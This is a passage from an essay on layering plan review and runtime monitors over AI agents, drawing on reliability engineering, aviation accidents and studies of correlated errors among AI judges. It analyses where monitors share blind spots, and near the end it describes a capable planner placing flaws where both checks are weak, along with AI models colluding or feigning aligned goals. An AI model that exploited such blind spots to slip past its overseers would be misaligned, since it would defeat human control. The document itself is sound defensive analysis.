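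The SEC also pointed to the lack of a check comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a check could enforce the invariant that the program never buys or sells more shares for a customer than the customer ordered. It would have caught the fault without anyone having to foresee that Power Peg would be reactivated.

Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, without knowing whether the earlier version was safe. This made things worse, because those servers still held Power Peg too, and incoming orders now activated it there. According to the SEC, the engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies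 that shut down automatically when they crossed a profit-and-loss limit.

An earlier accident had given Knight a chance to find the gap. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. This is close to the restart that Bostrom warned about, in which the repair prevents only an exact repeat. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

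### Flight 903: an automatic response at the wrong moment

Connecting an alarm to an automatic response has dangers too. On May 12, 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby trace the blank displays to a monitor that worked as specified.

The monitor was meant to detect a failure of an avionics bus, a data connection between the aircraft's electronic systems. It could not observe such a failure directly, so it checked for implausible data. The designers had assumed that the aircraft would never roll faster than 40 degrees per second and that any higher reading must come from a faulty bus. During the stalls, the aircraft did roll that fast. The monitor raised the alarm and the bus reset itself, which blanked the displays for a while, but the crew still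 recovered.

More testing against the monitor's specification would not have revealed the problem, because the specification was wrong for a stalling aircraft. In level flight, the reset would have been a brief nuisance. But the false alarm was most likely to occur when it would do the most damage, because the readings that triggered the reset came from extreme motion, when pilots most need their instruments.

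The designers could have made the trigger more reliable, for instance by requiring a sign of bus failure besides the roll rate. They could also have made the response less harmful. A warning light would have left the decision to the pilots, and resetting one display at a time would have left them some instruments even if the alarm was false. Littlewood and Rushby include the harm from such false alarms in their formula for the risk of a monitored system, and argue that designers should choose the condition, the response and the required reliability together. A monitor that can blank a pilot's displays in mid-stall must almost never raise a false alarm, while one that only triggers a warning can do so fairly often.

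## What two checks are worth when their failures are related

The share of flaws that both plan review and a runtime monitor miss equals the product of their miss rates only if the misses are unrelated. Since the 1980s, reliability engineers have studied how wrong that product can be, mostly by comparing programs that different people wrote for the same job. The same mathematics applies to two checks on one plan.

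### Flaws that are hard for both checks

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, derived the joint miss rate for two ways of finding faults in a program, such as testing it and analysing its code. To apply their result to a plan, sort the flaws into kinds. For each kind i, let

- p(i) be its share of all flaws,
- r(i) be the probability that plan review misses such a flaw, and
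- m(i) be the probability that the monitor misses it.

The averages r̄ = Σ p(i) r(i) and m̄ = Σ p(i) m(i) are the miss rates that separate tests would find. Assume that the two checks err independently on flaws of the same kind. Both then miss a flaw of kind i with probability r(i) × m(i), and over all flaws

P(both miss) = Σ p(i) r(i) m(i) = r̄ × m̄ + Cov(r, m).

The last term is the covariance, Σ p(i) (r(i) − r̄)(m(i) − m̄). It is positive if the monitor tends to miss the same kinds of flaw as the reviewer, and negative if the monitor is better at catching the kinds the reviewer tends to miss. Dividing the joint rate by r̄ gives the conditional miss rate, m̄ + Cov(r, m)/r̄.

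For example, suppose that 90% of flaws are easy, such as a payment for the wrong amount. The other 10% are hard, such as an account number that belongs to a different supplier with nearly the same name. Review misses 1% of the easy flaws and 60% of the hard ones, and the monitor misses 5% and 70%. For 10,000 flaws, these invented rates give:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
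| Number of flaws | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Review misses | 90 | 600 | 690 (6.9%) |
| The monitor misses, tested alone | 450 | 700 | 1,150 (11.5%) |
| Both miss | 4.5 | 420 | 424.5 (4.2%) |

If the two checks missed flaws independently, 6.9% × 11.5% ≈ 0.8% of flaws would get past both. Instead, 4.2% do, more than five times as many. The monitor misses 11.5% of all flaws but 62% of those that get past review (424.5 of 690), because review has already removed nearly all the easy ones. Hard flaws make up 10% of the original flaws but 87% of those that reach the monitor.

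A monitor's overall miss rate is therefore a poor guide to its value as a second check. Here are four monitors that might follow the same review:

| Monitor | Misses easy flaws | Misses hard flaws | Miss rate alone | Miss rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 70% | 11.5% | 62% |
| Better on easy flaws | 0% | 70% | 7% | 61% |
| Better on hard flaws | 5% | 35% | 8% | 31% |
| Strong where review is weak | 12% | 7% | 11.5% | 8% |

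After review, the monitor that catches every easy flaw is hardly better than the original, although it scores best in a separate test. The monitor in the last row has the same overall miss rate as the original but misses only an eighth as many of the flaws that get past review. Its covariance with review is negative, so the pair does better than two unrelated checks would. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that this is possible for pairs of programs. Littlewood and colleagues consider it more plausible for fault-finding methods, because people can choose methods that target different faults.

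Repeating the same kind of check cannot have this advantage. If a second reviewer works in the same way as the first, r(i) and m(i) are equal for every kind of flaw, and the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. In the example, the second reviewer would miss 52% of the flaws that the first one missed, not 6.9%. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the corresponding result for separately written versions of a program. If some inputs are more difficult than others, the versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

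The same formula works if some flaws count for more than others. Littlewood and colleagues weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail, and a company could instead weight each flaw by the damage it could do. If a hard flaw could do ten times as much damage as an easy one, the two checks in the example let through 4.2% of the flaws, but those flaws account for 22% of the potential damage.

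To estimate the covariance, a company can run both checks on the same set of known flaws and record which ones each check misses. The set needs enough hard flaws, since these account for nearly all the joint misses. The company must also watch for links between the checks that the formula leaves out. For instance, if the monitor examines actions less closely because a reviewer has approved them, the checks' errors are no longer independent, even on flaws of the same kind.

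### The experiment with 27 programs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, ran the best-known test of independence. They examined N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Estimates of such a system's reliability usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

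In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each version into the experiment only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more random inputs and compared every result with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

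Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number of inputs with two or more failures would be about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

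Some pairs' failures were much more closely related than the total suggests. One program from Irvine failed on only 936 of the million inputs, or about 1 in 1,000. Another, from Virginia, failed on 323, and the Irvine program failed on every one of those. As a second check on the Virginia program, the Irvine program would have had a conditional miss rate of 100%. But of the 90 possible pairs with one program from each university, counting only programs that failed at least once, 54 never failed on the same input.

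The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

In a later paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found that apparently different errors could make programs fail on the same inputs. Some inputs were special cases that caused difficulty in several parts of the problem. Two checks may likewise miss the same flaw for different reasons, so comparing how they work can't replace comparing what they miss.

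Despite the dependence, a majority vote of three versions was far more reliable than a single version, though far less reliable than a designer who assumed independence would have expected. The average single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average vote failed on about 40. Given the individual failure rates, a vote would have failed on about 1 if the failures had been independent.

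### Objections and a repeat with AI-written programs

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow real diversity. They expected a more rigorous process to remove most of the faults before the programs entered use. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare.

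In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Students had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA programs were small too, and that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that it left less room for diversity.

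Counting identical faults also doesn't show whether failures are independent, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not tested this. A NASA-led study did, with 20 programs from a development process much like UCLA's, and again rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that study.

Researchers still disagree about how much a better process can reduce the dependence between failures. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, cite later work by Cai and colleagues in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures greatly reduced joint failures. This is compatible with Knight and Leveson's result because they limited it to the program they studied. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but they did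 not reject using several versions.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

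Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can enclose the points when they form a long, flat triangle. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems contained this mistake.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Part of the drop in the average came from one bad program, which produced more than half of all the individual failures but could usually be outvoted by the other two in its trio. Voting couldn't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

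Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming problems in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They used twelve mostly small or older models and chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for them. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did.

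Voting among five model-written programs gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 24% when the same model wrote all five. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution barely changed which inputs a program failed on. If the same holds for checks, using one model with different prompts to review the plan and monitor it would add less protection than using two models.

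Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of AI-written programs in which a pair fails only if both programs fail. This arrangement is closer to plan review followed by a monitor. The pairs were more reliable than single programs, but the gain varied with the task, the programming language and the generation settings, and correlated failures remained.

### A check simple enough to be perfect

The covariance is hard to estimate when failures are rare. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating it when one of the two protection systems is very simple. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor.

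The primary system at Sizewell B runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. Its original target was to fail at most once per 10,000 occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the regulator later accepted once per 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. It is so simple that its design might contain no dangerous faults.

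Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand. If B is perfect, this never happens. A dangerous failure therefore requires that A fails and that B is imperfect.
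2. An imperfect B might still catch many of A's failures. Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for this and assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This assumption can only overstate the danger.
3. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on today's demand. The two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

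P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the third step with two urns. The first holds a ball for every possible demand, black if A fails on it. The second holds a ball for every design that B's engineers might have produced, black if the design is imperfect. A demand is a draw from the first urn, building B is a draw from the second, and neither draw affects the other.

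With two ordinary systems, by contrast, a single randomly drawn demand determines whether each one fails. A demand that makes A fail is probably difficult, so B is more likely to fail on it too. The bound avoids this problem because it depends on whether B could ever fail, rather than on whether B fails on this demand.

### How common causes come to dominate

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and doubt about one may be a reason to doubt the other. If engineers see A fail in a test, they may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the safety requirements. B's developers worked from the same requirements, so the engineers have more reason to doubt B too.

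Littlewood and Rushby collect all such doubts in one extra term. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + PA × PB,

where

- C is the assessors' probability that some fault common to both systems exists, in which case the formula assumes that both fail on every demand,
- PA is their probability that A fails on a random demand, and
- PB is their probability that B is imperfect.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that 1 in 100,000 could be a cautious value for C, based on a limit on such claims in the British nuclear industry. If PA is 1 in 1,000, as at Sizewell B, and PB is 1 in 100, their product is also 1 in 100,000. Adding C gives a bound of 2 failures per 100,000 demands. The value for PB is illustrative, because engineers had little experience estimating the probability that a design is imperfect.

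The next table keeps C fixed and improves the two systems:

| PA | PB | PA × PB, per million demands | Bound including C, per million demands | Share due to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 (no claim of perfection) | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 11 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 99.9% |

Between the second row and the last, the product becomes a thousand times smaller, but the bound only halves. Once C dominates, better engineering of either system barely lowers the bound. The remaining risk comes from what they share, such as the requirements.

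C also has to allow for any connection between the assessors' doubts, so part of it is caution rather than evidence of common faults. Littlewood and Rushby describe an alternative that requires no assumption about how the doubts are related. If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. That rate is far lower than any in the table, but there is up to a 15% chance that the true rate is higher.

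### Which runtime checks qualify

The bound depends on several conditions. Each system must be able to make things safe by itself. B must be simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect, and the evidence that it is perfect, such as a proof or a complete analysis, must cover every demand rather than a sample. The two systems must have no connection that C doesn't account for. The estimate of PA should come from tests that resemble real use, which is difficult for an agent whose jobs keep changing.

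A cap on the total amount paid is a good candidate for B in the supplier job. It needs only one counter and one comparison, so an engineer can examine every path through the code. If it works, it never lets the total exceed $420,000. However, even a perfect cap limits only the total, not who receives the money. Short code can also be wrong, like the faulty baggage gate in the tests by Reddy and colleagues.

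A model-based judge doesn't qualify. It is too complex for anyone to check every case, and tests have shown that it makes mistakes. The judge in Claude Code, for instance, missed 17% of the real overreaching actions in Anthropic's test. A single known miss makes PB equal to 1, and the bound becomes C + PA, which is no better than plan review alone. Retraining the judge to catch that action wouldn't restore the claim, because nobody could show that the judge would miss no others.

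Zhao and colleagues relaxed the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", meaning that B's failure rate is below a tiny number ε. If pB is now the probability that B does not meet this standard, the system fails with probability at most ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB. For a reactor with about 100 demands in its lifetime, ε might be 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance that B never fails. A judge that misses 17% of harmful actions falls far short of that standard. With ε at 0.17, the first term alone would usually exceed the miss rate of the earlier review.

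An imperfect check doesn't improve the bound, but it can still be valuable. A judge that caught 38% of the flaws that review missed, like the monitor in the example with easy and hard flaws, would prevent much harm. The company would have to establish that figure by testing the judge on flaws that reviewers missed.

### The risk of a monitored system

A reactor protection system waits for a demand, but an agent works continuously while a monitor watches it. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby work with rates per unit of time and add the cost of false alarms:

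risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2).

The part with c₁ covers harm that the monitor misses, and the part with c₂ covers false alarms. To apply the formula, suppose that the company now has an agent pay its suppliers every week from a reviewed plan. A monitor halts the run if a payment doesn't match an open invoice and the supplier's verified account. All the values below are invented:

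| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | Cost of an incident of wrong payments that the monitor misses | $20,000 |
| F_A | Rate of such incidents after plan review, apart from those in M₁ | 0.05 a week |
| P_B1 | Probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss one | 0.02 |
| M₁ | Rate of missed incidents due to something that the agent and the monitor share | 0.002 a week |
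| c₂ | Cost of halting a correct run | $500 |
| F_B2 | Rate of false halts if the monitor has a fault that causes them | 0.5 a week |
| P_B2 | Probability that the monitor has such a fault | 0.1 |
| M₂ | Rate of false halts due to something shared | 0.01 a week |

Without the monitor, the expected loss is $20,000 × (0.05 + 0.002) = $1,040 a week. With it, the bound is

$20,000 × (0.002 + 0.05 × 0.02) + $500 × (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1) = $60 + $30 = $90 a week.

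The shared mechanisms in M₁ account for $40 of the $60 from missed incidents. The company's books could be one of these mechanisms if the agent and the monitor both read invoices from them. Proving the monitor's code correct would save at most $20. Checking invoices against a separate source, such as the supplier's confirmation, could save more if it removed most of the shared cause.

Designers can also introduce a shared mechanism when they try to reduce false alarms. On February 8, 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam. The fuel computer in charge of moving fuel between the tanks could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarms unless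 both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers normally had better data. The second check therefore depended on correctly detecting whether the system it was checking had failed.

Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. An uneven distribution would have shown up much earlier in the flight, and checking for it would probably have caused few false alarms. In the supplier job, comparing account numbers before the first payment has a similar advantage over capping the total, because a cap takes effect only after money has gone to the wrong place.

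The second half of the formula can outweigh the first. If a false halt cost $20,000 instead of $500, perhaps because suppliers stopped deliveries over late payments, false alarms would add $1,200 a week. The bound would rise to $1,260, more than the expected loss without a monitor. Flight 903 was an extreme case of a false alarm that triggered a dangerous response. The company could test the monitor on past runs to find the rules that block correct payments, or have it hold only the suspicious payment and let the others go out on time.

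## What plan review and runtime checks have in common

In the weekly payment example, most of the remaining loss from missed incidents came from what the agent and the monitor share. Plan review and runtime checks can also fail for the same reason if they rely on the same list of hazards, records, systems, credentials or AI models.

### The same list of hazards

Plan review and runtime checks both require someone to decide beforehand what could go wrong with a plan. If both use the same list of hazards, as in the SafeGate design by Obi and colleagues, neither checks for a hazard missing from the list.

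Suppose the company's list covers wrong amounts, wrong accounts and duplicate payments, but nobody remembered that the company must withhold tax from payments to some foreign suppliers. The reviewer compares each planned payment with its invoice and approves it. On Wednesday the monitor makes the same comparison and lets the payments through. Both checks work as intended, and the company still breaks the law. A more careful reviewer or a more reliable monitor would still miss the error, because each would only make the same comparison more accurately.

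The company can reduce this risk by having different people write the two lists without seeing each other's work. It also helps if they use different methods. The reviewer can go through the plan's steps and ask how each might fail. The author of the monitor's rules can start from the harms the company wants to avoid, such as losing money or breaking a law, and ask what the first sign of each would be.

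### The A340 fuel emergency

The requirements for a system and its backup can also share a mistaken idea, as in the Airbus A340 fuel emergency of 2005. Each of the aircraft's four engines has its own feed tank in the wings. Two fuel computers refill these tanks from others in the centre, the outer wings and the tail. Each computer rates its own health, and the healthier one controls the refilling while the other stands by.

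The official British investigation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), found that the automatic transfers stopped at 19:34, about three hours after take-off. The computer in charge had probably lost the outputs that control the pumps and valves, along with those that carry warnings. It stayed in charge anyway, probably because earlier faults had led the standby computer to give itself an even lower rating. As the tank for engine 1 emptied, these warnings should have appeared:

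| Time (UTC) | Fuel in the tank for engine 1 | Warning due |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | Below 17,200 kg | Fuel is not moving from the centre tank |
| 21:14 | Below 14,000 kg | The same warning again |
| 01:28 | Below 4,000 kg | Fuel is not moving from the tail tank |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Fuel is not moving from the outer tanks |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel |
| 03:28 | Empty, and the engine loses power | |

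None of them did, because they all had to come from the failed computer. The separate low-fuel device would have raised its alarm when between 704 and 840 kg remained, but the warning computer ignored the device because one fuel computer was still sending data. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems, the failed computer staying in charge and the backup being ignored, to one conceptual flaw in how the designers assessed a fuel computer's health.

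The crew opened the fuel page six times during those hours, for about 12 seconds at most. The total was correct, the figures were the normal green, and nobody required the crew to check how the fuel was distributed. A fault message about one of the fuel computers early in the flight had not worried them, because crews of this aircraft type saw such messages on about half their flights. Littlewood and Rushby write that two engines flamed out. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the second engine recovered when the captain opened the valves that connect the tanks, and the aircraft landed on three engines.

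The general remedy is to take the monitor's rules from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The fuel distribution monitor that Littlewood and Rushby would have preferred is one example. Software requirements mostly describe tasks, such as moving fuel when a tank falls below a certain level. Critical software usually performs its specified tasks correctly, so a monitor that tests those tasks rarely finds anything, and it repeats any mistake in the specification. A safety case contains conditions that must stay true, so a monitor that checks one of these conditions can raise an alarm whatever caused it to fail.

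The table shows that a check needs to be independent as well as test the right condition. The warning due at 19:41 compared the fuel in the feed tank with the fuel left in the centre tank, which is close to what Littlewood and Rushby recommend. If an independent device had run the same test, the crew would have had nearly eight hours to respond. Airbus made a narrower correction, connecting the separate device's low-fuel signal directly to the warning computer so that the signal no longer depended on the fuel computers. At the rate the tank was emptying, this would have given the crew a little over 20 minutes.

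The remedy also depends on a complete safety case, because rules taken from it will not cover a hazard it leaves out, such as the tax on foreign payments.

### Shared records, systems and credentials

Two checks that rely on the same false record can both reach the wrong conclusion even if each works correctly. Littlewood and Rushby cite the 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which they attribute to software that mishandled spikes in sensor data. They warn that sensor data processing can be a single point of failure even where the rest of a system has diverse backups.

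In the supplier job, the reviewer may rely on the agent's summary of the old database, and the monitor may rely on a log the agent writes. If the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names, the mistake can appear in both. The company can make the checks more independent by getting the decisive facts from sources other than the agent. Bank records show which payments went out, and a call to a phone number that was on file before the job began can confirm an account number. Separate sources will sometimes disagree for harmless reasons, such as a supplier changing its name, so this will cause some false alarms.

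Shared infrastructure can disable a check without giving it any false information. On the A340, one computer sent both the commands to the pumps and the warnings that the pumps were not working. An agent and its monitor may likewise run on the same server or depend on the same model provider. In the supplier job, an outage that stops both is usually harmless because the payments wait. It is dangerous if the monitor stops and the payments continue. The bank can prevent this by requiring a fresh approval from the monitor before it releases each payment.

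Credentials need the same separation. If one administrator's account can both approve plans and change the monitor's rules, anyone who takes over that account, or any agent that runs under it, can defeat both checks. The company should have one person approve plans and another control the monitor, and the agent should not have access to either account. Separate accounts give less protection if both people report to the same manager, who wants the payments sent by Friday.

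### The same AI model, or a similar one

Running the same model twice adds almost no independent check. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models accept or reject items with known answers. The items included 400 solutions to maths problems, half with a planted arithmetic error, and 357 programs, 157 with a planted bug. When a model judged the same items again, the typical correlation between its errors was 1.0, the maximum. A majority vote of three such judgements was hardly better than one. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

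These correlations describe a hidden score that Li and Hai assume lies behind each yes or no. In a simplified version of their model, every judge is right with probability p and every pair has the same correlation ρ. As the number of judges grows, the share of wrong majority votes approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each judge is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the result is 14%. One judge alone is wrong 20% of the time, so an unlimited number of judges removes less than a third of the errors. With independent judges, the share would fall to zero.

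Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual rate. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, when one was wrong, another was wrong 72% of the time. Across six leading models, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as within Google's Gemini family (0.40). These correlations are between the errors themselves, so they are not comparable with Li and Hai's figures.

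The leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller open-weight models (a correlation of only 0.07). A weaker model can therefore be a better second check than its accuracy suggests. In the 400 pairs, the six leading models were wrong 11% of the time and the open-weight ones 34%. A correlation of 0.07 implies that a typical open-weight model would be wrong on about 43% of the pairs that a leading model got wrong, whereas a second leading model was wrong on 54% of them. The weaker model would still make a poor gate alone, because a judge that is wrong a third of the time is likely to block many sound actions.

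*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among hundreds of earlier models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. When Kim and colleagues used some models to mark the answers of others, each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A model that reviews plans could approve a flawed step for the same reason.

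Some of this overlap may come from difficult questions rather than similar training. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items of one dataset. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Differences in difficulty could explain this, and a few of the labels may be debatable. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was for leading models, the average correlation among those models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. The cause doesn't change how many flaws get past both checks, but it affects the remedy. More information may help judges with difficult cases, while overlap from similar training calls for a different kind of judge.

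Using a different kind of AI judge may not be enough to make errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two models of another type and again found related errors. The judges may all have read the written instructions too literally, which would make the instructions part of the common cause.

People's errors may overlap less than models' errors do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These correlations don't show how often a person and a model make the same error. Anthropic's test of Claude Code comes closer to measuring this overlap, and its judge caught 88% of the dangerous commands that people had approved.

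### Safety techniques that fail under the same conditions

The same concern applies to the methods that developers use to make AI systems safe in the first place. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- developers are unwilling to accept what it costs in money or performance;
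- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere;
- judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it;
- models apply what they learned in safety training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it might fail |
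|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
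| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not act | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The three techniques that take the fewest resources to add to current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Together they cover every condition except the last, though there is some doubt about the resources debate requires.

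These are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and some are uncertain. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of the comparison. They call it promising for defence in depth because it differs so much from the techniques they examine. Their reasoning is convincing for a spending cap at the bank, which works the same way however the agent was trained, but less so for a model-based judge. The judge is usually trained in much the same way as the agent, so most of the same conditions could affect it. Collusion also becomes possible whenever one model monitors another.

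### Monitors that need AI to see

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers should trust AI components as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards that check their behaviour at runtime. To check whether an action is safe, a guard needs a picture of the current situation and knowledge of how it can develop. Engineers can often write down that knowledge, such as the physics of braking, but building the picture can be much harder.

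A guard that checks whether a drone stays within a certain area needs no AI, because an ordinary navigation system supplies the drone's position. A self-driving car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, and finding them usually takes AI. If the guard uses the car's own picture of the road, it will miss any pedestrian the car has missed.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle. Each change disrupted its tracking, so it never correctly predicted her path. A runtime check using the same tracking would have lacked that path too, even if it calculated braking distances perfectly.

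Giving the guard its own AI perception helps, but nobody can show that two such systems fail independently to the standard that safety-critical systems require. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby think that tests can support modest confidence in independence, and they propose an arrangement of layers that needs no more than that:

1. The main AI system drives the car.
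2. A second AI system, with its own perception, looks only for danger. It can be simpler, for example by treating every object as a box to avoid without deciding what the object is.
3. A conventional emergency system without AI brakes when something is too close.

Suppose the main system takes an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. The second AI system can change lanes earlier, just in case. Its job is to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, so it doesn't have to be right every time. The guarantee depends on the emergency system, which engineers can analyse completely. Nuclear plants use similar layers: a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system.

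The last layer may be too crude to support the guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that one study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and that emergency braking mainly addresses forward collisions. In one set of tests, current systems did not help against sideways collisions at intersections. The layers can also interfere with each other, because the main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brakes.

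Sometimes it is easier to change the job so that a simple check is enough. A shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need AI to look out for other traffic. In the supplier job, a model may have to read emails to decide whether a change of bank details is genuine. But if the company accepts no changes between Monday's review and the last payment, a guard only has to compare two account numbers.

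### When flaws are not random

All these measurements describe flaws that arise without regard to the checks. But if a capable planner can predict what review and the monitor will notice, the flaws in its plans may be concentrated where both are weak. Past tests would then be a poor guide to how often both checks will fail.

A flawed plan can pass review even if the model that wrote it had no intention to deceive. Suppose a company has a model write new plans until one passes review, or trains the model to write plans that pass. Both practices favour sound plans, but also plans whose flaws the reviewer cannot see.

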